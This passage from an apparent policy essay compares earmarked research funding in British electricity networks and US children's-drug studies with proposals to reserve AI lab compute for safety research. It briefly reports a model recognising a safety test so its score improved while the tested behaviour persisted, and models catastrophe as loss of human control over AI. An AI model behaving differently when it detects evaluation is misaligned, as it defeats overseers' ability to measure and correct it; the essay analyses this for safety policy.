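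The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case from 2025 shows a more serious problem than the one Ren and colleagues described. A new ability improved the model's safety score by helping it recognise the test, but the behaviour the test was meant to detect remained. Subtracting expected capability gains from the score would not have revealed this.

### Safety research by AI agents

AI agents may soon make it easier for labs to turn money into safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, excessive flattery and violations of privacy. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models without human help. In all ten cases, it found fixes that improved scores on the relevant public benchmarks without making the models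 less capable.

If such results continue to hold, a lab could estimate how much a given amount of compute will improve a particular safety score. That would make one part of safety research resemble scaling, and managers who favour predictable returns would have less reason to neglect it. The improvements also came from training aimed at each failure, so scaling alone can't explain them.

However, this applies only to failures that someone already knows how to measure. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", in contrast to measuring common failures. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so a model that stops flattering users in a benchmark may still flatter them elsewhere. A fix that works on today's models can also fail on more capable ones.

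Making experiments easier to run may also not reduce the most demanding part of the work, which is checking the results. If agents completed 1,000 projects like those in the earlier example of an imperfect safety test, 45 good ones and 190 bad ones would pass, and someone would still have to work out which were good.

If each project takes one unit of resources and a thorough check of each one that passes takes 20, the projects take 1,000 units in total and the checks take 4,700. Making the agents twice as efficient would cut the total by only 9 percent. A lab that skipped the checks would save far more, and its benchmark results would look just as good. Agents might eventually do the checking too, but people would first need a reason to trust them, especially if the agents share the flaws they are looking for.

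Automation could also make competition for chips more direct. If agents can do work that now depends on a few experts, safety research could use almost any amount of compute, and each chip it used could instead be used to train or sell a better model. A shortage of people would then no longer be a good explanation for safety's small share of compute. Managers would have to decide how much compute to give uncertain safety projects, and agents that are good at raising benchmark scores would give them many more projects with predictable results to choose instead.

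## Electricity companies: research cut by competition and restored by earmarked money

If managers prefer research with predictable results, one remedy is to give them money earmarked for less predictable research. Since 2005, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has offered such money to the companies that run local electricity networks. These companies had almost stopped doing research after the government privatised them in 1990.

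### Research before and after privatisation

Before 1990, the Central Electricity Generating Board, a state monopoly, produced and transmitted electricity in England and Wales. It had three laboratories, and its research budget reached £64 million a year by the early 1980s (Frame, Hannon and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in regulated electricity distribution networks*). The government then broke up the Board and sold most of the industry. The new generating companies had to compete for sales. The regional companies that deliver electricity to homes remained monopolies because a second set of cables in every street would be wasteful. A regulator capped their prices.

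Both kinds of company cut research. Jamasb and Pollitt (2015), in *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D*, found that the generators' spending fell after privatisation and recovered little in the 2000s, mainly because foreign companies bought many of them and their British subsidiaries lost the capacity to do research. For example, the successor to National Power, one of the largest generators, did less research after a German company took it over in 2002.

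Frame and colleagues report that the regional network companies' research spending fell to about £1 million in 2003/04. Jamasb and Pollitt's *Electricity Sector Liberalisation and Innovation* (2009) gives £2.1 million for the same year, probably because the lower figure includes only joint projects through one research provider. Ofgem's *Regulatory Impact Assessment for Registered Power Zones and the Innovation Funding Incentive* (2004) put the companies' research spending at less than 0.1 percent of revenue, compared with an average of 2.5 percent across British industry. One leading provider had lost 85 percent of its research income from these companies since 1990.

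Privatisation can't explain the whole decline. The number of patents in the industry was already falling in the 1980s, and so was government spending on energy research, largely because of cuts to nuclear research. Ofgem also accepted that the networks had changed little during the 1990s and might not have needed much research. But by 2004, many old cables and substations needed replacing, and wind farms and other small generators were connecting to networks designed to carry power in one direction.

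### How a price cap discouraged research

Under the price cap, a network company could change its prices each year by RPI − X, where RPI is the rate of inflation and X is an efficiency target that the regulator sets. With inflation at 3 percent and X at 2, the company could raise prices by 1 percent. If it cut costs faster than the regulator expected, it kept the difference as profit. Every five years the regulator reset the cap to reflect the lower costs, and customers then received the savings.

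A company that cut its research budget therefore earned more immediately, while a successful project might not save money until after the next review. Ofgem illustrated this with a project that costs £5 million over five years and then saves £1 million a year for 20 years. The table shows the project's value in today's money at a discount rate of 6.5 percent. All the figures are Ofgem's except the £4.7 million, which follows from the others.

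| | Value to the company | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays and keeps all the savings | £3.6m | 0 |
| Company pays and keeps five years of savings | −£1.1m | £4.7m |
| Customers pay 80 percent, company keeps five years of savings | £2.1m | £1.6m |

In the second row, the company knows exactly what the research will save but still turns down the project, because most of the benefit goes to customers. The price cap creates this spillover, and the delay before the savings begin makes it worse.

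Delay also affected which projects companies chose to do together. One joint project had produced a device that finds faults in underground cables by detecting gases that seep up through the soil. The device took seven years and £130,000 to develop. Ofgem published an estimate that using it nationwide would save about £47 million a year. The estimate may be generous, since it came from EA Technology, which sells the device, but even a small fraction of those savings would have justified the cost. By 2004 the companies' rules for joint research allowed no more than three years for development, so they would not have started the project.

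### The Innovation Funding Incentive

Ofgem considered repaying companies only for successful research, but thought this would leave them with too much risk and give them little reason to share results. It also rejected a simple research allowance because a company could keep the money as profit. In 2005 it introduced the Innovation Funding Incentive instead.

1. A company could spend up to 0.5 percent of its revenue on eligible technical research.
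2. It recovered 90 percent of the cost from customers in the first year. This share fell to 70 percent by the fifth year and averaged 80 percent.
3. If it didn't spend the allowance on research, it lost it.
4. It published a yearly report on its projects, their cost and their possible benefits. Ofgem could audit the work and reduce a company's allowance.

Ofgem had no reliable forecast of what the research would yield. Its consultants listed about 20 possible innovations, gave each a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of success, and estimated how much it might save and how soon. They estimated the total benefit at £443 million, compared with a cost to customers of £57 million. The inputs were rough guesses, but a seventh of the estimated benefit would have covered the cost. Ofgem also limited the possible loss, so that the average customer would pay about 60 pence a year if companies used the whole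 allowance.

The payment could still encourage poor projects. Suppose the project in Ofgem's example has only a 50 percent chance of success. If customers pay 80 percent of the cost, the company gains about £0.6 million on average, but customers lose about £0.8 million. The company would go ahead even though the project is worth slightly less than it costs. Reports, audits and the rule that companies pay part of the cost themselves were meant to prevent this.

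Ofgem's *Reports by Distribution Network Operators (DNOs) on Innovation Funding Incentive (IFI)* (2009) records an increase in research spending from 0.08 percent of revenue in the scheme's first six months to 0.33 percent in 2007/08, when the companies spent £12.1 million. Some of the increase may be existing engineering work that companies relabelled as research once customers were paying for it. But the rise began just as the payments did, after more than a decade of decline, so the scheme probably caused most of it.

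Ofgem promised early on to continue the scheme until 2015 so that companies could plan longer projects. Spending still levelled off at about £13 million. Only one company had reached its limit by 2007/08, and some complained that the rules on eligible research were too narrow.

### A competition for larger trials

Ofgem was still concerned that the price cap led companies to pursue quick savings instead of research whose benefits would come later. In 2010 it introduced the Low Carbon Networks Fund, again paid for by customers, which offered up to £500 million over five years for trials that could help networks cope with renewable power, electric cars and electric heating.

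The fund set aside £80 million for small projects and £320 million for large ones. Companies competed each year for the large awards, and a panel of experts assessed their bids. The companies had to explain what new knowledge a project would produce and how they would share that knowledge with other companies. They also paid 10 percent of the cost, which they could recover if they delivered what they had promised. The remaining £100 million was for rewarding successful projects.

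Four companies that supplied figures had been spending between £5 million and £10 million a year on other research, and the fund added about £30 million a year. Pöyry's *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016), which Ofgem commissioned, found that the six network groups' innovation teams grew from 33 staff in 2010 to 133 in 2015. Other research spending stayed about the same, so the fund did not simply replace it. But the companies did not add much of their own money, and Pöyry concluded that innovation was still not part of their core business.

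The companies also left much of the fund unused. They won all £64 million available for large projects in the first year but only £22 million in the fifth. Over the five years, they received 67 percent of the money for large projects and 37 percent of that for small ones. Frame and colleagues suggest that, after years of doing little research, the companies had too few people who could design and run it. They think Ofgem should have started with more small, early-stage projects and increased the budget as the companies gained experience. A lab that let its safety teams shrink might have the same difficulty expanding them later.

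### What customers got for their money

By 2016 the fund had produced benefits worth about a third of its cost. Pöyry estimated that the eventual net benefit could be 4.5 to 6.5 times the cost. Ofgem summarised the evaluation more cautiously, putting the net benefit at about three times the cost if only the companies that ran the trials adopted the results, and much higher if every network did.

Most of these benefits were still forecasts, based on figures from the companies that had received the money. The evaluators also had to guess how much would have happened without the fund. After consulting academics, they assumed 20 percent, but acknowledged this was very uncertain. Government subsidies for renewable power, for example, would have put pressure on network companies to connect new generators anyway.

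Frame and colleagues instead judged the quality of the evidence. They read more than 100 documents from completed projects and scored each result from −4 (strong evidence against adopting an innovation) to 4 (strong evidence in favour), so a project could succeed by showing clearly that an idea did not work. This is a fairer measure of exploratory research than the citation counts in the Hughes study.

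Projects on monitoring the network often produced strong evidence in favour of adoption. Many projects on operating it scored between −1 and 1, meaning they settled little. Trials of batteries were especially inconclusive, and different trials of flexible electricity demand reached conflicting conclusions. Some had poorly designed experiments, even though almost half of all projects had a university partner.

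Most of the work was also cautious. Companies usually tested equipment that was new to them at a single place on the network, and few studied how to coordinate many devices over a wide area. One likely reason is that Ofgem judged success by whether a company delivered the promised parts of a project, such as a demonstration, rather than by how much anyone learned. This favoured projects with predictable deliverables, even though the money was earmarked for uncertain research. Companies may also have had little reason to report disappointing results.

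Patent data are more encouraging for the industry as a whole. The former state companies had almost stopped patenting by the early 2010s, and the new funding did not change this. But electricity's share of all British patents had barely fallen after privatisation, and patents on wind and solar power later reached record levels. Equipment manufacturers abroad also took over some of the research. Jamasb and Pollitt argue that commercial pressure led to more inventions per pound spent on research, though it shifted the work towards products that were nearly ready to sell.

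### A temporary scheme that became permanent

Ofgem hoped that companies would eventually innovate without special funding. From 2013 it introduced price controls, called RIIO, that were supposed to reward innovation as part of normal business. It kept earmarked funding as a time-limited addition. The Network Innovation Allowance pays for smaller projects and normally allows a company to spend 0.5 percent of its revenue on them. The Network Innovation Competition replaced the awards for large projects, and the Strategic Innovation Fund later replaced the competition.

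After the 2016 evaluation, Ofgem proposed cutting funding for the annual electricity competition from £90 million to £70 million and told companies to "deliver more innovation for less". It also required them to agree on a joint research strategy, which dealt with one of the main criticisms of the earlier fund. The allowance for smaller projects was £278 million under the next price control, according to Energy Networks Association slides.

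The current price control for transmission and gas networks runs from April 2026 to March 2031. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) keeps both the Network Innovation Allowance and the Strategic Innovation Fund, and companies still lose any of this money they don't spend. Ofgem has not tested whether companies would continue the research at their own expense, although the first scheme began more than 20 years ago.

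*Creating protective space for innovation in electricity distribution networks in Great Britain* (Lockwood, 2015) found that the funding met strong political opposition at first because it conflicted with the prevailing approach to regulation. Ofgem added the funding schemes to the existing rules one at a time, and Lockwood considered the result incomplete.

### Pooled research in the United States

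In the early 1970s, US senators proposed a federal research programme funded by a levy on electricity. To avoid this, American utilities set up the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that they funded jointly. Most utilities were regional monopolies, and regulators generally let them pass the cost of their contributions on to customers.

An invented example shows why the threat of a levy mattered. Suppose 100 utilities of equal size each contribute 1, and the research produces benefits worth three times its cost. Each utility receives 3. If one stops paying but can still use the results, it saves 1 and loses only 0.03, its share of the 3 in benefits its contribution had produced. Every utility therefore has an incentive to leave, but they would all be worse off if they all left. The threat of a compulsory levy removes that incentive because a utility that left would expect to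 pay anyway.

Competition also weakens the arrangement because, when rival companies all learn the same way to cut costs, they have to pass most of the saving on to customers. Each company then pays 1 for research that adds little to its profit, and would rather spend the money on something its rivals can't use. As American states prepared to open their electricity markets in the 1990s, utilities became less willing to fund the Institute's shared work, and it let them pay for selected programmes instead of contributing to everything.

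Jamasb and Pollitt describe several studies that link competition to lower research spending. A study of 195 American utilities between 1990 and 2000 found that research fell around the time of deregulation. Another study, of 70 generating companies in 15 countries, found a similar pattern, with the largest decline after the introduction of a wholesale market, where generators compete to sell power. In the European Union, electricity companies' research spending fell from €3.8 billion in 1985 to €1.1 billion in 2004, after adjusting for inflation. Governments cut their own energy research by 59 percent over the same period, so competition was probably not the only cause.

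Evidence on inventions is less consistent. One study found that patents by equipment manufacturers fell by about 20 percent after a 1992 law began to deregulate American electricity. They had risen by about 50 percent in the six years before, and the study does not explain why. Another study found more renewable-energy patents in countries with more competitive electricity markets, but better wind and sunshine in those countries may explain the difference.

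The closest evidence on exploratory research comes from telecommunications. A study of 17 former monopolies in Europe found that they applied for more patents but published fewer scientific papers after their markets opened to competition. If patents reflect applied research and papers reflect basic research, competition shifted effort from basic to applied work. But companies in a competitive market also have more reason to keep discoveries secret, which could produce the same pattern without any change in what they studied.

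### What AI labs lack

Ofgem could make earmarking work partly because it already regulated the companies' revenue. It had access to their accounts, decided which research was eligible and could reduce an allowance if a company misused it. No regulator has this kind of authority over AI labs, which decide for themselves what to count as safety research. If someone offered to pay 80 percent of its cost, labs would have a strong reason to relabel product development as safety research.

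Network companies also have customers who can't switch to another set of cables, so the companies could recover research costs without losing business. A lab that raised its prices to pay for safety research could lose customers to one that didn't. A levy on every lab would avoid this, as long as labs in other countries also paid it or couldn't easily take the customers.

The levy would have to be larger than the one in electricity to make much difference. At 0.5 percent of revenue, Anthropic would have paid about $81 million in the first half of 2026, about a fifth of the earlier rough estimate of its spending on safety compute. The same percentage had a large effect on network companies because they were spending almost nothing on research.

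Customers may also be the wrong people to pay for research. Jamasb and Pollitt object that charging for it through electricity bills takes a larger share of income from poor households, who may never benefit from research that takes decades. They would prefer general taxation. The case for taxation is even stronger for research on AI catastrophes, which would protect people whether or not they use AI.

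Network companies can share results more easily because they serve different regions and do not compete. Even so, four of them said that disputes over intellectual property made it harder to work with partners. AI labs have more to lose by sharing, especially if a safety method also makes a model more useful. They have less reason to hide a method that only makes a rare catastrophe less likely. Labs might therefore object least to a fund's publication requirement when it covers research of this second kind, which the market rewards least.

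A fund could also pay researchers outside the labs, but they would need access to the most capable models. Equipment makers in the electricity industry had a similar problem. Laboratory tests of a new device were not enough; they also had to try it on a real network, which only the network companies could allow. Ofgem's payments gave these companies a reason to cooperate. A fund for AI safety would need to give labs a comparable reason to open their models to outsiders, or the money would mostly pay for research on weaker models.

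## Children's medicines: studies firms were paid and required to do

Ofgem mostly let network companies choose what to study. Since 1997, the US FDA has rewarded drug firms for doing studies in children that the agency specifies, and it grants the reward whether or not the results favour the drug. Since 2003, the law has also required firms to do some of these studies without a reward.

### Prescribing without evidence

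Doctors may prescribe an approved drug to a child even if the firm has tested it only in adults. Before 1997, more than 80 percent of approved drugs had no information about children on their labels, according to the FDA. Doctors could not simply scale down the adult dose. A child with cancer may need less of a drug than an adult, or more because the child's body breaks it down faster, according to an explanation quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

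Firms had little reason to study their drugs in children. Children are a small market for most drugs, and trials in children are hard to run. Firms were also already selling these drugs for children, and a trial could reduce sales by revealing a danger. For example, trials that firms ran to earn the FDA's reward supplied most of the evidence that some antidepressants increase suicidal thinking and behaviour in children, and FDA advisers then recommended a prominent warning.

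Drug trials in children are a kind of safety research that brings firms little return, but they are much less exploratory than alignment research. Researchers know what to ask, such as how quickly a child's body clears the drug, and have standard ways to answer it. The trials are therefore a better test of remedies for spillovers, where the benefits of research go to others, than of remedies for results that are hard to measure.

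In 1994 the FDA encouraged firms to collect more data on children, without requiring it or offering anything in return. Few new studies followed, according to *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007).

### Six more months without competition

In 1997 Congress offered firms a reward called paediatric exclusivity. The U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs* sets out how a firm earns it.

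1. The FDA decides that information about a drug could benefit children's health and sends the firm a written request, which describes the studies and sets a deadline.
2. The firm has 180 days to accept the request or decline it.
3. If it accepts, it carries out the studies and submits its reports by the deadline.
4. The FDA has 180 days to decide whether the studies "fairly respond to the written request", follow accepted scientific principles and meet its reporting rules.
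5. If they do, the firm gets another six months before competitors can sell cheaper generic copies.
6. The FDA orders the firm to put the results on the drug's label, even if they are negative or inconclusive.

FDA's *Qualifying for Pediatric Exclusivity Under Section 505A* explains that a firm may propose a request, but the FDA doesn't have to issue it. The extra six months apply to all the firm's products with the same active ingredient that still have a patent or other protection. A firm that tests a pill in children can therefore also delay competition for its adult skin cream. A drug with no protection left usually can't earn the extra six months.

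An invented example shows why the reward does not depend on a favourable result. Suppose the trials cost $10 million, the reward is worth $50 million, and the drug has a 15 percent chance of proving safe and effective in children. If the firm received the reward only for a favourable result, its expected reward would be $7.5 million, less than the trials would cost, so it would decline the request. Yet if doctors are already giving the drug to children, they urgently need to know that it probably doesn't work. Rewarding only favourable results would also tempt firms to design trials that make their drugs look better.

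Rewarding any completed study also has a drawback, because the firm gains nothing by doing better work than the FDA requested. The FDA therefore has to specify the studies well, and an internal committee reviews every request before the FDA sends it.

### Results on the label

By early 2007 the reward had led to more than 300 studies and to label changes for more than 115 products. About a third of those changes showed an important difference between children and adults in dose, safety or effectiveness. The reward probably caused most of this research, since the FDA's earlier encouragement had achieved little.

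By 2022, 1,000 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) had new information about children on their labels. FDA's *Annual Pediatric Labeling Changes Summary Through 2021* attributes only two to ten label changes a year between 2007 and 2021 to the reward programme. Most of the later changes therefore probably came from the requirement, or from studies that counted under both laws.

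### What firms earned

Li and colleagues estimated the profit on nine drugs that had earned the reward, choosing one from each of nine areas of medicine. They estimated the cost of the trials from the firms' reports to the FDA and combined it with sales figures. Their method amounts to this formula:

profit = ½ × 0.5 × 0.7 × S / 1.08^t − 0.7 × C

S is the drug's annual sales after discounts, and the ½ is there because the reward lasts half a year. Li and colleagues assumed that a firm keeps 50 percent of sales after production and marketing costs, and 70 percent of that after tax. They discounted the result at 8 percent a year for the t years until the firm's protection ends. C is the cost of the trials, which the firm can deduct from its taxes. The table shows five of the nine drugs.

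| Use studied in children | Annual sales | Cost of trials | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $3,811m | $10m | $508m |
| Depression and anxiety | $2,147m | $50m | $242m |
| Attention deficit disorder | $602m | $43m | $70m |
| High blood pressure | $302m | $15m | $41m |
| Bacterial infection | $28m | $19m | −$9m |

The reward depends on how well the drug sells, mainly to adults, not on how much the study helps children. The reflux drug earned its maker $74 for every after-tax dollar spent on trials, while the maker of the antibiotic lost money. A diabetes drug earned $134 million, the median profit among the nine drugs, although the FDA found the trial data insufficient to recommend it for children.

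These nine drugs sold unusually well. Five had sales above $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of the 59 drugs that firms submitted between 2002 and 2004. The median drug of the 59 had sales of $181 million a year. With typical trial costs and three years of protection left, the formula gives a profit of about $14 million for that drug. That figure is probably too high, because Li and colleagues left out some costs, such as animal studies and developing a liquid form for children.

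Li and colleagues also considered halving the reward to three months. They found that eight of the nine drugs would still have made a profit, but warned that firms might stop studying drugs with low sales. A uniform cut would save buyers the most money on best-selling drugs but could end some barely profitable research.

A later study covers 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. For 31 of them, at least one trial showed that the drug was safe and effective in children, according to RAPS. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* reports that the study found a median investment in trials of $36.4 million and a median net return of $176 million.

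Cancer drugs show a similar gap between payment and benefit. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* compares the $156 million total cost of trials for four drugs with the roughly $1.2 billion in revenue from the extra months of exclusivity. Only one of the four gained approval for children. Learning that the other three should not be used routinely in children may still be valuable, but it's hard to argue that it had to cost so much.

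Patients, insurers and public health programmes pay for the reward because they wait longer for cheaper copies. Suppose a drug sells $1 billion a year and generic competition would have halved spending on it. Buyers then pay an extra $250 million over six months. At the median cost Li and colleagues found, $12.3 million per written request, that could have paid directly for about 20 sets of trials.

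The researchers who studied the 54 drugs suggested that governments consider funding such trials directly. Direct funding would also work for drugs whose patents have expired. Congress may have preferred exclusivity because it never appears in a budget, while legislators would have to find money for direct funding in each one.

### Compulsory studies that arrive late

A 1998 FDA rule first required firms to study some drugs in children. A federal court struck the rule down in 2002 because it exceeded the agency's authority, and Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act the next year (Karst 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*). The Act applies when a firm seeks approval for a new active ingredient or a new use, among other things. It exempts most drugs for rare diseases.

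The FDA often lets a firm sell a drug to adults before it finishes the studies in children. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) tracked the required studies for new drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. Firms had completed 55 percent of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, but only 24 percent by the original deadline. More than half of the studies had received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years.

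| Main purpose of the study | Average planned length | Completed, of those due |
|---|---|---|
| How the body handles the drug | 3.2 years | 71% |
| Safety | 5.3 years | 56% |
| Whether the drug works | 6.5 years | 47% |

Even when the law required all three kinds of study, firms were more likely to finish the quicker ones. This resembles the pattern in cancer research, but longer studies are also harder to carry out. Parents may not want to enter a child in a randomised trial when a doctor can already prescribe the drug. Public records contain little information about the reasons for delays, so McGonigle and colleagues couldn't tell which firms were reluctant to do the studies and which had trouble carrying them out.

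Doctors waited longest for label statements that a drug lacked safety or benefit in children. These took an average of 8.3 years to appear, compared with 5.7 years for approvals for children. Only seven drugs received such a statement, so the difference may not reflect deliberate delay.

Until 2026, firms risked little by missing a deadline. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) points out that the FDA could send a public letter only after a firm missed the final date. The agency could also seek an injunction or seize the drug, but it could not impose fines. A law passed in February 2026 allows penalties for firms that show a lack of due diligence, but only after they have had 45 days to answer a letter. It's too early to know whether this will make firms finish their studies sooner.

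Karst, a lawyer who writes about the FDA, objects that a compulsory study can make a profitable drug worthless. He adds that a firm might be able to avoid the study by applying to sell a generic copy of its own drug, since the Act does not cover generics, and then withdrawing the original. He knows of no firm that has done this.

A firm can sometimes earn the reward for a study it already has to do, if the FDA includes the study in a written request. Under draft guidance, the FDA would no longer always allow this. Rewarding compulsory work seems wasteful, but some commenters told the agency that the change could reduce the number of studies, according to RAPS.

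### The European rules

Since 2007, the European Union has required firms developing a new medicine to agree a plan for studies in children with the regulator. Firms that complete the plan can receive six more months of protection. Many of these studies are late too. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* followed medicines that European regulators authorised for adults between 2010 and 2014. After a median of seven years, firms had completed 38 percent of the studies, and had completed all the required trials for only 17 percent of the medicines.

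Studies that firms planned to finish after the medicine went on sale were 89 percent less likely to be complete. Firms may postpone the most difficult studies, which would explain part of this. But a firm also has much less reason to hurry once it is earning money from the medicine.

The EU is now replacing these rules. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that a new regulation and directive will enter into force on 23 December 2026, with most provisions applying from December 2028. The new laws bring the rules on children's medicines into the general law on medicines and make the study plans more flexible. EPTRI, a European research network for children's medicines, welcomes the changes but says that research on children still lacks dedicated funding.

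### A written request for AI safety

In a similar scheme for AI, an outside body could ask a lab to test, for example, whether a method that stops a model from deceiving users still works after more reinforcement learning. The request would specify the models, the number of training runs, the deadline and the payment. The lab could decline. If it accepted, an outside evaluator would check that it had done the work properly, and the lab would receive the same payment whether the method worked or failed.

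This would let a manager easily forecast the return on a study without knowing what it would find, because the lab would know roughly what the study would cost and exactly what it would earn. The lab would also lose less if it discovered that its own safety method doesn't work. Because an outsider would choose the question, the lab couldn't collect the money for product development it had relabelled as safety research.

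The scheme would suit research that can be described in advance, such as checking whether early tests of alignment predict how models behave later. Labs are discouraged from paying for that work themselves because others would share the benefits. The scheme would suit exploratory research much less well, because nobody could write a useful specification for a method that no one has thought of yet, and a researcher who found something more promising halfway through would have to ignore it or renegotiate the request.

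### What could replace exclusivity

Six more months of patent protection would mean little to an AI lab. Banning competitors from releasing similar models for six months might be worth a great deal, but it would also make being first more valuable, which could intensify the race between labs.

Cash would be simpler, but the payment would have to replace the revenue the chips would otherwise have earned. If each dollar of compute would have earned two dollars of revenue, roughly Anthropic's recent average, a study that used $10 million of compute would cost the lab $20 million in revenue. A funder could instead supply extra compute for the study, so the lab would not have to take chips from another team.

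Another possibility is a reward that the lab can sell. Since 2012, with a gap after the programme lapsed at the end of 2024, the FDA has given vouchers to firms that develop drugs for rare childhood diseases. A voucher entitles its holder to a faster review of a different drug. *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget* (Lerner, Shehan and Porco, 2026) lists recent sales at between $150 million and $200 million. Because firms can sell them, vouchers are valuable even to a small firm with no best-selling drug. But the FDA awards a voucher only if it approves the new drug, so vouchers don't reward negative results. In AI, a faster review could also mean less scrutiny of a more dangerous model.

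Governments could also require safety studies. The American and European delays suggest that governments should demand the most important results before a lab releases a model. Users would then wait longer for useful models, as patients would have waited longer for effective cancer drugs without accelerated approval.

Timing is harder in AI because a lab may replace a model within months. A drug stays the same for decades, so a six-year study can still help children who need it. Requests to AI labs would have to focus on short studies, or on questions that matter for many generations of models.

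The FDA also has an advantage that an AI regulator could not easily copy. It can request a trial of a known drug in existing patients, and children's bodies, unlike some AI models, don't respond differently because they are being tested. Anyone requesting AI safety research would also have to guess which dangers future models will pose.

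## Proposals to reserve part of a lab's compute for safety

Several proposals would guarantee safety researchers a share of a lab's resources and let them choose the projects. This suits exploratory research better than requiring a written request, which can only cover a study that someone has already thought of. OpenAI made a voluntary guarantee of this kind when it pledged 20 percent of its compute, but nobody outside the company could enforce it.

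### How much to reserve

Gan notes that *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share would come from the whole budget, which covers salaries as well as chips.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring American labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, meaning research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The main purpose is to slow capability research, and the customer minimum would let labs keep earning money.

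The group is confident that strict limits would be right once AI can do all of a lab's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that date range from 2027 to 2030. For now, it recommends trying out a minimum share of compute for safety, set between 5 and 20 percent.

The table puts both proposals on one scale, using Gan's assumed division of compute. It treats the share of budgets that Bengio and colleagues propose as a share of research compute and counts all of it as safety compute.

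| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| A third of research for safety | 37% | 18% | 45% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% |

Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week in July, so even the middle row would be a large change. In the last row, safety research gets five times as much compute as at the start, while capability research loses nine-tenths of its share.

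Other proposals would give safety research more time or redirect resources to it only when danger increases. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, common standards and speed limits among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Extra time would especially help slow safety projects, which are the most likely to finish too late, but researchers also need chips to make use of that time.

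In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and at what level. Once a lab crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers, building new applications, or making AI and society safer. They leave open how best to divide resources among these uses. They want early measures to have little downside if the risks turn out to be small, which is harder to achieve with a fixed minimum that applies from the start.

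### The White House accord

The US government has so far asked labs to monitor their models and submit to oversight, rather than to reserve compute for safety. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as participants in the meeting. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams will check that the controls work, independent auditors will assess them, and a committee of each company's board will oversee the results.

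As Gan points out, the accord reserves no compute for safety research and does not specify which other use should be reduced. Its promises cover monitoring, controls, audits and oversight, so a lab could keep them while ending its exploratory safety research.

The accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

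### From 5 to 14.8 percent in Gan's model

Gan's model shows what giving safety a larger share of compute might achieve under one set of assumptions. It follows a single lab from when AI can do all the lab's coding to when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. This takes 18 months at full speed. The lab initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers.

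The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability over the whole period is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

H is the sum of the risks in each month. At full speed P is 75 percent, which makes H 1.39. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces every later risk, as described earlier. The amount it adds each month depends on s, the percentage of compute that goes to safety:

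learning = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5))

The first 0.5 stands for what the lab learns without reserving compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so raising s from 5 to 14.8 almost triples the compute for safety but speeds up learning by only 36 percent. That still lowers H to 0.86 and the probability of catastrophe to 58 percent.

In this version all the extra compute comes from customers, whose share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value. The 14.8 percent is the largest constant share possible with that loss of value, and Gan doesn't present it as the ideal amount.

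For the same loss, safety work reduces risk more if it comes early. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls to 5 percent by the time the lab has made half the possible progress in capability. Under this schedule, the probability of catastrophe is 51 percent. Knowledge gained early reduces more of the future risk, and customers lose less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. A much simpler schedule, which drops from 26 to 5 percent in one step, brings the probability to 52 percent, so most of the gain doesn't depend on setting the schedule precisely.

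These probabilities depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the early schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The model can't show that safety research works, because Gan assumes that it does.

The model also does not test whether predictable returns crowd out safety research, because a regulator chooses the shares and the lab has no aims of its own. Gan assumes the initial 5 percent, so the results would be the same whether managers had chosen it because they distrust uncertain research, fear their rivals, or had no good projects left to fund.

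### Who should give up the compute

The extra compute could also come from capability research. Each percentage point taken from it extends the 18 months by about three days. This gives safety knowledge more time to grow, so a point taken from capability research reduces H 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

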